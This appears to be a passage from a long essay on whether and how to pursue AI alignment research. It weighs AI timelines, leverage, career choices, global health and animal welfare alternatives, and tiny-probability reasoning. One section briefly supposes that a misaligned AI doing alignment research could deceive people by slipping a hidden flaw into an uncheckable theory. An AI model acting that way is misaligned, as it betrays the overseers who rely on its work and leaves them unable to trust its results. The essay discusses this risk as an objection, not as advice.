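Cotton-Barratt put rough numbers on the argument by asking researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimate was that AI was only 0.22 times as likely to arrive within twenty years as in twenty to seventy years. But they thought the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total, and that work on the nearer problem would be 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what it required. Multiplying 0.22 by 10 and by 1.5 gives 3.3, so an extra year of work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as one aimed at late arrival.

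The probabilities are now out of date. "Soon" in 2015 meant before about 2035, and most of the recent forecasts in the table fall within that period. The rest of the reasoning still applies, but someone today might set the boundary for "soon" at 2030.

The calculation also assumes that her work doesn't affect how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt tried the opposite assumption, that the field grows in proportion to the work already done. If a group of researchers makes the field 1% larger now, it will still be 1% larger when AI arrives. In the illustrative example, the total would rise from 20,000 to 20,200 if AI arrives early, or from 200,000 to 202,000 if it arrives late. Either increase raises the chance of success by about 0.11 percentage points, so the work helps no more if AI arrives early, and late arrival gets 80% of the weight because it is more likely.

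Under this second model, the institute's estimates made work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the nearer problem. The ratio would have been higher, but the researchers thought less had been done so far on the nearer problem. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and tentatively favoured more work on early scenarios. Individual estimates varied enough to reverse the answer. For example, estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times.

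A person can often tell which model is closer to her own case. If she would spend the year testing a safety measure on a current AI system, she should give extra weight to early arrival, because most of the benefit is direct. Early arrival deserves little extra weight if she would spend the year teaching students who go on to teach others, since much of that benefit comes from growth.

### When early arrival leaves too little time

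Using logarithmic returns also means assuming that alignment could be solvable at short notice. But suppose it needs at least fifteen years of experiments, each depending on the results of the last. If AI arrives in five years, she is in a strong-misalignment world and has no leverage as an alignment researcher, even if the field is tiny.

She may be unsure whether alignment needs a fixed minimum amount of work before any of it does good. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and that without such a minimum, a year of alignment research does 10 units of good under early arrival and 2 under late arrival. If the minimum exists, her work does no good under early arrival but still does 2 units under late arrival. If she is 50% sure that it exists, her work does an expected 5 units of good under early arrival, which is still more than 2. She would have to be more than 80% sure before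 late arrival deserved more weight. This correction applies only to a fixed minimum, since the logarithmic formula already covers the chance that alignment needs too much work.

Even if she is that sure, early arrival is a reason to campaign for a delay, and she can use the weights to compare campaigning with alignment research aimed at late arrival.

### What later arrival is worth

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

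If this happens by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading American companies to do it, in a world much like the present one. AI would then improve very quickly, and people would have little time to use AI systems they still controlled for safety work. By the end of 2035, China might be ahead, and governments and businesses would have had almost a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, the United States and China would be about equally likely to lead, and AI would probably improve more slowly once it was doing the research.

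If AI arrives later, people who worry about it have more time to recruit, save money and improve their plans. MacAskill and Taylor say that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. After eight more years at that rate, it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large. But if returns are logarithmic, each extra year of work is less valuable when the total amount of work is larger.

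AI timelines affect donors and researchers differently. If a donor's investments grow as fast as the field, she can pay for as large a share of its work in 2035 as in 2027. A researcher can't save her working years and earn interest on them, although she can become more skilled. Forethought makes the related argument that a shortage of time would make it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027, so there might be too few people able to use the money available.

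The note's most original argument is about what happens after people avoid an AI takeover. Preventing one is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of avoiding four other failures, assuming in each case that humanity had avoided the ones before it. These are Taylor's figures, followed by the overall result for each of them:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
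|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great war | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They think carefully enough and cooperate | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Taylor's value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill's value of the future | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

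Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 is still clearly the best date. The main disadvantage of 2027 is that rapid progress could let a few people seize power. The main disadvantage of 2045 is that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, might control more of the future.

Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, by 29% on Taylor's figures and 54% on MacAskill's. If the two dates were equally likely, a person should therefore concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk by at least that much more in it than in the 2035 scenario.

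Many researchers could meet that condition. If the field's total work grew by a factor of 2.1 to 6 over the extra eight years, logarithmic returns would make a researcher's year 2.1 to 6 times as effective under early arrival, well above 1.54. Forethought also thinks that experienced people who can start immediately should probably focus on shorter timelines, while donors should focus on dates nearer 2035. But someone who needs three years of study before she can contribute would miss a 2027 arrival, so she would have almost no leverage as an alignment researcher in that scenario.

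For people who want to improve a future without a takeover, the note tentatively favours the case where AI arrives in 2045, because humanity is then more likely to have avoided a takeover. Suppose a project would improve such a future by the same amount whenever AI arrived. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% with early arrival and 80% with late arrival, the project would be worth a third more with late arrival.

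The note's figures are very rough. Taylor puts the chance that enough people with good values will have power in the 2027 case at 57%, while MacAskill puts it at 16%. This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because their comparison between dates depends only on ratios, but neither of them has much evidence for the ratios either. They say that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have made early arrival look best. They also assume that nearly all the value of the future lies in outcomes close to the best possible. Someone who mainly wants to save people alive today has much less reason to adjust for how well the distant future would go.

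### Should she take a master's degree?

The choice between studying and starting work can depend heavily on leverage. Multiplier considers someone who wants to work on AI policy and can either start immediately or take a master's degree from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which employers would care more about the rest of her career.

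If she assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, the two plans are equally valuable. Starting now gives her seven years of work. Getting the degree first leaves five, but she would be 1.4 times as effective, so those five years would be worth seven without the degree.

The post then replaces the arrival date with the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. These include decisions made before AI becomes transformative and later ones about how to use it. The post attributes the shares to Ryan Greenblatt, who roughly endorsed them in conversation. This distribution is later than his forecasts of AI capability, which put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031.

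| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share × leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

Ignoring the leverage figures, she should get the degree, because she gives up the 15 points before 2029 but gains 18, which is 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036. Including the leverage figures raises her loss to 45 and leaves her gain at 18, so she should start work immediately.

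Assuming that her work is three times as effective before 2029 reverses the answer. Starting work is the better choice if this multiplier is above 1.2, and at 3 the degree would have to double her effectiveness to be worth taking. The figure of one-third for the period after 2036 makes no difference, because the degree neither helps nor harms her by then.

There are good reasons to expect a multiplier above 1. Few people are working on the problem now, and someone acting soon has a better idea of which companies, politicians and techniques will matter. But the figure of 3 has weak support, because it comes from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question, and the post says the multipliers may be "totally wrong". The multiplier is also for worlds where AI arrives early, while the 15% is for all important decisions made before 2029, including some that will matter because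 AI arrives late. So 3 might be too high for the period as a whole.

Her circumstances could make the degree the better choice again. The calculation assumes that she could be useful immediately and would do nothing useful while studying. If she could keep doing more than 60% of her usual work alongside the degree, she would lose less than 18 points, and the degree would be better even with a multiplier of 3. It would also be better if nobody would give her a relevant job without it.

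A degree is fairly flexible, since she can use it in whatever situation she finds in 2029. Research designed for AI in 2045 is riskier, because by then other people may have done the same research and its assumptions about how developers build AI may be wrong.

### Slow research when time is short

Some alignment research would take people decades to finish. Researchers in agent foundations, for example, try to work out mathematically what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. If AI arrives in five years, dropping such work seems natural.

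*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that long-term research keeps its value even if capable AI arrives soon, because AI systems could finish it. Human researchers can use the remaining time to state the problems clearly, remove confusions and develop part of a theory. Once AI systems can do research, people can direct them to continue from there. Without that preparation, people would have to rely more on the AI systems to decide which problems are worth solving. The argument applies best to theoretical work that would otherwise have no practical use for decades.

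Research that would take people thirty years need not be hopeless when AI is only five years away, if AI can do the work much faster. Kokotajlo's view of alignment gives this idea some support. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he doubted that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but found it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years.

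One serious objection is that the AI systems doing the research must already be trustworthy. A misaligned system could produce a theory with a hidden flaw, which would be hardest to notice in abstract work that no experiment can check. Kokotajlo's estimate also assumes that these systems are aligned and honest. So the plan needs a period in which AI systems are good enough to do the research but not yet able to deceive people or cause a catastrophe. If AI improves very quickly once it automates its own development, that period could last only a few months.

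Supporters can answer part of this objection. People who have spent five years on a problem can check an AI system's solution better than people who have never studied the problem. They may be able to define in advance what a solution must prove, or find tests that a bad theory would fail. This gives someone doing slow research now a reason to work first on how to recognise a right answer, and to leave long calculations or large pieces of software until AI can do them easily.

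AI companies would also have to let their systems do the work. One reader of the argument said that researchers may need to convince a company's leaders that a subject is worth the computing power. Another replied that outsiders could keep using publicly available models because several companies compete to sell access. That would help only if companies kept selling their best research systems. They might stop if those systems were too dangerous to release, or more valuable for their own research.

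Even if the handover works, slow research takes time that could go to other work. One critic guessed, without giving a calculation, that short timelines reduce its usefulness by a factor of about ten, and preferred work on existing systems or on policy. If a finished theory would be worth 20 times as much as a quick safety project, the slow research would still be worth twice as much as the project after a tenfold reduction. If the theory would be worth only 5 times as much, the research would be worth half as much as the project.

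## Comparing alignment with other altruistic work

AI could also undo or overtake whatever a person does instead of alignment research, so she has to value both options under the same assumptions about AI and about whether future generations count. She also has to consider replaceability for both, because if somebody else would have taken her research job, somebody else would probably have taken her job at a malaria charity too.

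### How AI changes the value of three kinds of work

Suppose she considers three futures. In the first, AI doesn't transform the world for at least 45 years. In the second, powerful AI arrives in ten years and kills everyone. In the third, it arrives in ten years and does what its developers intend. The figures below are illustrative, and each row has its own unit, so the rows can't be compared.

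| | Late AI (40%) | Early catastrophe (20%) | Early aligned AI (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained by a child treated now | 60 | 10 | 80 | 58 |
| Years of benefit from a reform that takes five years to win | 40 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| Good done by a year of preparing for an aligned future | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4.8 |

Treating a child's disease now does almost as much good with AI as without it. The catastrophe would take fifty years from the child's life, but aligned AI might add twenty through better medicine. On average she gains 58 years from treatment, close to the 60 she would gain in a world without AI. AI has more effect on how long this work remains useful. If an aligned AI cures malaria in ten years, nobody after that will need the treatment she received.

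A reform of animal welfare law, or of a country's courts, loses more than half its value because the farms or courts it was meant for may not exist after early AI, whether that AI goes well or badly. Some reforms would last. If this one had a 25% chance of surviving into an aligned future and working for its full forty years, the average time it works would rise from 19 to 22.5 years.

Preparation covers problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded. One is AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems can suffer and, if so, what people would owe them. Another is that a few people could use obedient AI to seize power. This work would be worthless if a catastrophe occurred, and less urgent if advanced AI arrived late, because many other people would have time to do it.

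Preparation is also worth more when alignment is more likely to succeed. Let p be the chance that developers align powerful AI, and Q the chance that the future then goes well in other respects. The chance of a good future is p × Q. If p is 80% and Q is 50%, that chance is 40%. Adding a percentage point to p raises it to 40.5%, while adding a point to Q raises it to 40.8%. An extra point is worth more on whichever of the two is less likely. Mia Taylor's figures for AI arriving in 2027 put the equivalent of Q at about 21%, so anyone who shares them and thinks p is higher than that should prefer a point on Q, unless it is too much harder to gain, which it may be.

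### Advice for global health and animal welfare

Global health is the easiest alternative to quantify. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, now applies a standard of one year of healthy life per $100 to health projects (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). If a malaria charity would give up $200,000 a year in donations to have her instead of the next-best applicant, her work is worth about 2,000 healthy years annually at that rate, or 20,000 over a ten-year career.

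The funder raised its planned 2026 giving to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the coming years. It wants to fund the best projects while they are still short of money, and to give charities time to grow. AI was a secondary reason. If AI makes the world far richer, fewer people will need aid later, so a fixed amount of money does more good if donors spend it soon.

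These changes have opposing implications for someone choosing a career. Coefficient Giving halved its standard to reach the $100 figure, so the least effective project it funds now does half as much good per dollar as before. But charities that suddenly have more money need people to spend it well, which could make a skilled employee more valuable. Much work also remains. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes.

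Most health funding still takes little account of AI. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth $10–30 million, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the vast majority of its own work on health and growth does not focus on transformative AI. It suggests that AI could compress decades of medical progress into a few years, which would leave clinical trials, regulatory approval and distribution as the main obstacles. Trial networks take years to build, so preparing them might be worth more than looking for another drug. Coefficient Giving also invites research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change, which suggests that nobody has a settled method.

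Aligned AI may not soon make aid unnecessary. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) finds AI most promising in medicine, crop breeding and weather forecasting. But poor countries have usually grown rich by manufacturing with cheap labour, and automation elsewhere could remove that advantage. AI could also help authoritarian governments watch their citizens, and could reduce elites' need for a productive workforce. Rethink Priorities warns that the problems AI solves best may not be the ones that keep countries poor, and it still regards traditional health programmes as important. If this is right, treatment is likely to remain useful for some time after powerful AI arrives.

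In animal welfare, the main question is how long a victory will last. Lizka and West (2025) point out in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* that McDonald's might not honour a pledge to buy cage-free eggs, or even exist, after AI had transformed the economy. They advise advocates to count only the benefits that come before such a transformation, unless there is a specific reason to expect a reform to survive it. One estimate of a Polish campaign's cost-effectiveness assumed that companies' commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. The median falls to 9 years under an alternative schedule that allows for AI.

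They also suggest a simple model in which a reform has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete each year. A pledge that takes effect immediately and would otherwise last thirty years is worth 8.6 years of benefit. If advocates need five years to win the pledge, it is worth only 5.1 years. Without AI, the delay would have postponed the benefits but not reduced them.

*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* recommends campaigns for immediate changes at companies, and practical help for farmers and shops, over legislation that might take years. According to *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, cattle farms take about 18 to 22 months to respond when people eat less meat, and chicken farms take less, so even this indirect method could help some animals before transformative AI arrives. In *Preparing the Animal Movement for AGI*, Kankyoku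 (2026) is concerned that the movement's plans rest on outdated assumptions, including that its budget of about $300 million a year will always be its main constraint.

All of this advice is tentative. Lizka and West wrote their review in about two days and concluded that radical changes to the field were not yet justified. But the arguments all support choosing quick projects over slow ones if AI arrives early, so the best alternative to alignment may differ from the one she would have chosen five years ago.

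### Problems that alignment leaves behind

People who prepare for an aligned future mostly do research. In *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay revised in March 2026, the author argues that this is a mistake if transformative AI arrives within the next decade. The argument is:

1. Even if developers align AI, other problems could ruin the future, such as the mistreatment of AI systems, malevolent rulers, or a moral error that nobody corrects.
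2. These problems resemble philosophical questions on which people have made very little progress in 300 years, so ten more years are unlikely to solve them.
3. Failing at any one of them could be catastrophic, and most research addresses only one.
4. So people should look for ways to make it more likely that all of the problems get solved, instead of researching each one directly.

The third premise is stronger than it first appears. Suppose there are six such problems and each has an independent 70% chance of being solved. The chance of solving all six is then only about 12%. A researcher who raises one problem's chance from 70% to 80% increases the chance of solving all six by about 1.7 percentage points. Raising each problem's chance by 5 points would increase it by about 6.

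The author considers four broader approaches. People could study which approach is best, though they would soon have to act. They could pause AI development. They could build AI about as capable as humans, use it to work on the problems, and pause before superintelligence. Or they could try to steer a superintelligence towards solving the problems itself, which would require training it in philosophy, where even experts struggle to judge the best work. The author prefers a pause but doubts that anyone can achieve one. AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but they are ignoring the other problems, apart from a weak effort at Anthropic.

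A reader replied that an aligned superintelligence would probably solve the remaining problems, which would make alignment the most important one after all. This would also undermine the calculation above, which treats the six problems as independent. If a single wise AI solved either all of them or none, the chance of solving all six could be 70% instead of 12%.

The author answers that people use "alignment" to mean either that an AI works out what is right and does it, or that it does what people want. Nearly all alignment research aims at the second, which could leave many problems unsolved. Most moral philosophers condemn factory farming, for example, yet it continues because people want cheap meat. Perfectly obedient AI could even worsen concentration of power, since a dictator who had it would no longer need the loyalty of soldiers or police. The reader's reply therefore works only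 for the first, more ambitious kind of alignment.

A better objection to the essay's conclusion is that ten years of research could do good even if it doesn't solve these problems, just as alignment research can be worthwhile without a guarantee of success. Researchers don't have to solve the problem of tyranny to design a rule that stops one executive from secretly controlling a company's AI. Another reader made a related point, that most of the problems on the list look soluble and several are matters of governance. Research on rules that companies could adopt soon seems a much better bet than research that must first settle a question in moral philosophy.

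### What one researcher can contribute

To compare any of this with alignment research, she needs to estimate Δp, the amount by which her work would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. She can calculate it from four inputs: the total risk, the share of that risk the whole field will remove, her share of the field's work, and the part of her work that nobody else would have done.

The size of the field is the only input with a recent count. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A reader thought the count was much too low because it left out dozens of organisations. The technical figure also includes safety work other than alignment.

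If the technical field stayed at 600 people, it would do 6,000 researcher-years of work over the next ten years. If it kept doubling every three years, it would do about 24,000. If it kept doubling and the count of 600 had missed three out of four researchers, the total would be nearly 100,000. The other inputs in the table are illustrative.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
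| Total risk of catastrophe | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of it that the field removes | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Researcher-years over the next decade | 100,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Part of her work nobody else would do | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that her ten years make the difference | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Expected lives saved, of eight billion | 40 | 33,000 | 2.7 million |

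The result in the middle column, for example, is 0.2 × 0.1 × (10 / 24,000) × 0.5. The optimistic result is about 67,000 times the pessimistic one. This range somewhat exaggerates her uncertainty, because she is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about all four inputs, but no one could honestly claim that an estimate of this kind is accurate to within a factor of ten.

The largest source of disagreement is the share of the risk that research can remove, which varies by a factor of 40. This share already accounts for the possibility of strong misalignment, so she shouldn't count it again. In the optimistic column, for example, the field removes 20 percentage points of a 50% risk, so the probability of strong misalignment can't be higher than 30%.

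It is hard to judge how replaceable a researcher is. If a laboratory has fifty good applicants for one position, the researcher it hires adds only the difference between her work and that of the person it would otherwise have hired, plus whatever that person does instead. If she starts a project that nobody else would have thought of, most of the gain is due to her. AI could make researchers more replaceable in both cases. If agents like those Chen and colleagues tested end up doing most routine alignment work, ten years of human work will be a much smaller share of the total.

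Dividing the field's achievement equally also assumes that the last researcher contributes as much as the average one. Under logarithmic returns, with 10,000 researcher-years already done and 24,000 still to come, the last researcher-year is worth a little under 60% of the average. This difference matters much less than the uncertainty about the other inputs.

She can legitimately average over the three columns, but the result is sensitive to the probability she gives the optimistic one. If she thinks all three are equally likely, her expected Δp is about 1 in 8,900, and almost 99% of that comes from the optimistic column. Her answer then depends mostly on whether that column's probability should be one third or much less.

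She doesn't need an accurate estimate of Δp to choose. If the eight billion people alive would each lose about forty healthy years in a catastrophe, preventing it is worth 320 billion healthy years. Her malaria work was worth 20,000, so alignment is better if her Δp is above 1 in 16 million. The middle estimate is about 67 times higher than that, and the pessimistic one is about 12 times lower. Even if she were 99% sure of the pessimistic column and gave the optimistic one only 1%, alignment's expected value would still be about 50 times that of the malaria work. She could reasonably give the optimistic column less than 1%, but then she should be able to say which of its inputs is wrong.

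### Very small chances of very large benefits

A factor of 50 that comes from a 1% chance may seem suspect. Always choosing the option with the highest expected value, known as expected-value maximisation, does have strange consequences when the chances are small enough and the benefits large enough.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this with a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and barely changes the risk, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, her ticket would give her 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

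The two philosophers prove that every theory about such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up a guaranteed benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A timid theory sometimes allows a person to turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. In the third kind of theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

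Expected-value maximisation is reckless if there is no upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be. If there is a limit, it is timid, because a prize close to the limit can hardly get any better. Timidity also has the odd result that events in a distant galaxy could change what somebody on Earth should do, since how close the world is to the limit may depend on how much good exists in remote places. Under recklessness, any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. Someone who defends alignment research by appealing to recklessness may therefore have to abandon it for a bizarre scheme with a tiny chance of producing infinite happiness.

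Compromising between these theories is also hard. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if a person handles her uncertainty about them by maximising expected utility, giving reckless theories any credence at all will make her reckless.

These problems are most relevant to longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks whether the distant future is too unpredictable for this to be true. He compares spending $1 million on humanity's survival with spending it on something that does good soon. He assumes that the first option raises the chance of humanity surviving the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion, which he calls an extremely conservative lower bound. Later events can also cancel the benefit, since a different catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that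 the money helped to save, or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity if it had died out.

If humanity eventually spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the survival project is better as long as the chance of such an event is below about 0.018% a year. At that rate, the project's effect would last about 5,500 years on average. Tarsney thinks the true rate could plausibly be higher or far lower.

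He finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for somebody who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views about the world, this result depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. One of his scenarios has 300 million people living around each star, and another has computers around each star running the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives. The second is about 3 × 10^16 times as valuable. If a person gave it a one-in-a-million chance, it would still account for almost all of the expected value, so her decision would depend on a scenario she was nearly certain was false.

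The chances in the table are much larger than these. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the middle estimate of 1 in 240,000 is about the risk of dying on a 350-mile drive, and people wear seat belts for much shorter trips. The pessimistic estimate is about the risk of driving 0.4 miles, which is small but still more than ten trillion times the devil's final odds. A person can refuse to act on chances of 1 in 10^21 without ignoring chances of 1 in 240,000.

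She may not need expected-value maximisation. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Almost everybody agrees that such an option is better. On its own, a small chance of saving millions of lives doesn't dominate saving a hundred for certain, because the second is more likely to save at least a hundred. But she is also very uncertain about how well the world will go regardless of what she does. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) shows that when this background uncertainty is large enough, the option with the higher expected value often does dominate. This approach supports most ordinary expected-value reasoning but avoids most of its conclusions about extreme long shots.

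Small chances cause a more practical problem when nobody knows whether a project will help or do harm. A project with a 10-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 9-in-a-million chance of causing one is worth only a tenth of what its supporters may think if they overlook the risk of harm. Lizka and West reject the argument that huge stakes justify speculative work for animals in the distant future, because they think such work could easily backfire. The same concern applies to alignment research that might help companies build dangerous AI sooner.

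### The wish to make a difference oneself

Some people accept all of these calculations and still prefer to treat malaria. In the middle estimate, an alignment researcher has a 99.9996% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives, while at the malaria charity she would almost certainly save somebody.

*On the desire to make a difference*, by Hilary Greaves and her co-authors, discusses people who are drawn to relieving poverty even though they accept that reducing existential risk has a higher expected value. It distinguishes wanting the world to be better from wanting to be the one who makes it better. These desires usually support the same action, but they can support different ones when a person also dislikes the risk of achieving nothing.

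For example, another charity will save ten people if a coin lands heads, and nobody if it lands tails. A donor can either save ten people whatever happens, or save 21 people on tails and nobody on heads. These are the total numbers of people saved:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Donor saves 10 for certain | 20 | 10 |
| Donor saves 21 on tails only | 10 | 21 |

Both options give a 50% chance that exactly ten people live. Otherwise, 20 live under the first and 21 under the second, so the second stochastically dominates the first. A donor who hates the idea of achieving nothing may still choose the first. Her choice is worse for the people she wants to help, and its only advantage is that she can be sure she contributed.

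The loss is greater when many people insist on making a difference personally. Imagine 10,000 donors who can each save one person for certain or take a separate 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option, they save 10,000 people. If they all take the chance, they save about 20,000, and the probability that they save fewer than 10,000 is less than one in a million.

Alignment researchers are in a slightly different position because their chances of success aren't independent. If strong misalignment is true, they all fail, so a larger field doesn't make success nearly certain. But the group's chance is still far from tiny. In the middle column, the whole field lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and humanity would lose that reduction if every researcher rounded her own contribution down to zero and left.

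The wish to make a difference may still be a useful rule of thumb. People tend to overestimate speculative projects, especially their own, and somebody who insists on visible results is less likely to waste a decade. The wish could also affect how well a researcher works. If she needs to see that she has helped somebody, she may be miserable in alignment, and her Δp should reflect that.

### Counting only people alive today

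The comparison with malaria counted only people who are already alive, so the case for alignment doesn't have to rely on future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue the same about preventing catastrophes in general in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They think standard cost-benefit analysis, which democratic governments already use, is enough to justify doing much more prevention. They also think governments shouldn't use the longtermist argument, because it would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people living now.

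The usual method starts from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. According to *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, US agencies routinely value an average American's life at $10 million or more. The same reasoning, applied to COVID-19 with an assumed death rate of 0.44%, implied that society would be willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be more than 200 times as deadly, so even a 1% chance of one is a bigger danger to the average person than the virus was.

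If the lives of about 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, a 1-in-240,000 reduction in risk is worth about $14 billion to the United States alone. Even the pessimistic estimate of a 1-in-200-million reduction is worth $17 million. If employing her for ten years costs $3 million, the government should pay for her work in either case.

Alignment research can pass that test and still not be the best use of her time. In the pessimistic case, her research saves about 1,600 healthy years, while her work for the malaria charity could have saved 20,000. Global health work is a much stronger competitor than most government spending because it saves a year of healthy life for so little money. This gives some support to the view in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* that a strong priority for AI safety probably requires some concern for people who don't exist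 yet. On the figures here, it requires that concern only if her Δp is below 1 in 16 million, because above that the benefit to people alive today is reason enough.

Ignoring future people makes a much bigger difference to the case for delay, because people may die while they wait for cures from aligned AI. According to *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, supporters of delay treat these deaths as negligible compared with the loss of all future generations, but someone who counts only living people can't. About 60 million people die each year. If aligned AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to make up for them.

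Unlike a long pause, alignment research doesn't delay the cures AI could bring, as long as the research doesn't slow AI down. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has more reason than a longtermist to prefer research to a long pause. But if she thinks strong misalignment is likely, she would prefer the pause, because aligned AI would otherwise never arrive to cure anyone.

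## Dividing one person's remaining time

A person who has compared a year of alignment research with a year of her alternative work still has to decide how many years to give each. Hedging by giving five years to each is usually a mistake for one person, even when she is very unsure about strong misalignment, although a community should hedge in roughly this way.

### Why one person should usually concentrate

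One researcher does too little of the total work to noticeably reduce the value of doing more. In the earlier illustration, her ten years raised the total work on alignment from 20,000 researcher-years to 20,010. Under logarithmic returns, her last year would be worth only about 0.05% less than her first. If alignment beats malaria work by more than that in year one, it will still be the better choice in year ten, unless she learns something in between that changes the comparison. Investors spread their money because a big loss would hurt them more than an equal gain would help. Someone who cares about the total good that everyone does has much less reason to avoid risk with her own share of it.

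A community can use up its best opportunities. Suppose it has 30,000 researcher-years to divide between two problems with logarithmic returns, and one problem is twice as important as the other. It should put 20,000 into the more important problem and 10,000 into the other, because an extra year then does equal good on either. If it has instead put in 25,000 and 5,000, an extra year does 2.5 times as much good on the less important problem, and a newcomer with a ten-year career should spend all of it there. If she divided her years in the community's ideal two-to-one ratio, she would do only 60% as much good.

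People who can coordinate should also consider who does which job. *Personal fit*, a reference page on the idea, points out that someone may then help the community most in a job that suits her less well. Suppose Ana would do 4 units of good a year in alignment and 3 in policy, while Ben would do 3 in alignment and 1 in policy, and there is one job of each kind. Although Ana would do more good in alignment, she should take the policy job, because together they will then do 6 units a year instead of 5.

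### When splitting makes sense

Few people can do difficult mathematics for ten hours a day, but the argument for concentrating assumes that her tenth hour of work is as good as her first. If she does good research for five hours a day and poor research after that, she loses little by spending the remaining hours on mentoring or a charity's accounts.

Trying two kinds of work is also a good way for her to find out which suits her. Once she knows, she should concentrate on that one.

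Moral uncertainty is a harder case. Suppose she is 60% confident that future generations matter as much as living people and 40% confident that only living people count. If she weights the good each option would do under each view by that view's probability, she will normally still find one best option. Some philosophers think this makes everything depend on the view with the largest stakes. They would treat her moral views like parties in a parliament, each with some influence over what she does. If she agrees, she can divide her money more easily than her career. She could work on alignment and give $10,000 a year to malaria charities without training for a second profession. At Coefficient Giving's standard of $100 per year of healthy life, her donations would buy about 100 years of healthy life annually.

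Exhaustion is the most practical reason not to put everything into one project. Suppose she can raise her output by half by working evenings and weekends, but will burn out after three years and do nothing useful afterwards. She would do 4.5 years' worth of work in total. If AI arrives after three years, that is more than the 3 she would have done at a normal pace, but if AI takes at least ten years, it is less than half of what she could have done. She would need to be about 79% sure of the early date for overwork to increase her expected output. *How to make your career plan*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists burnout among the risks that deserve most attention because the harm may be permanent.

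### Personal fit

How good she would be at alignment research may matter more than any general argument about it. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as how well someone can expect to perform compared with the typical person in the field. *Personal fit* instead compares her with the people likely to take the job if she doesn't. If she would be twice as productive as the average researcher, but so would everyone else on the shortlist, her fit is excellent by the first definition and only average by the second. The second definition is better for estimating what her employer gains by hiring her.

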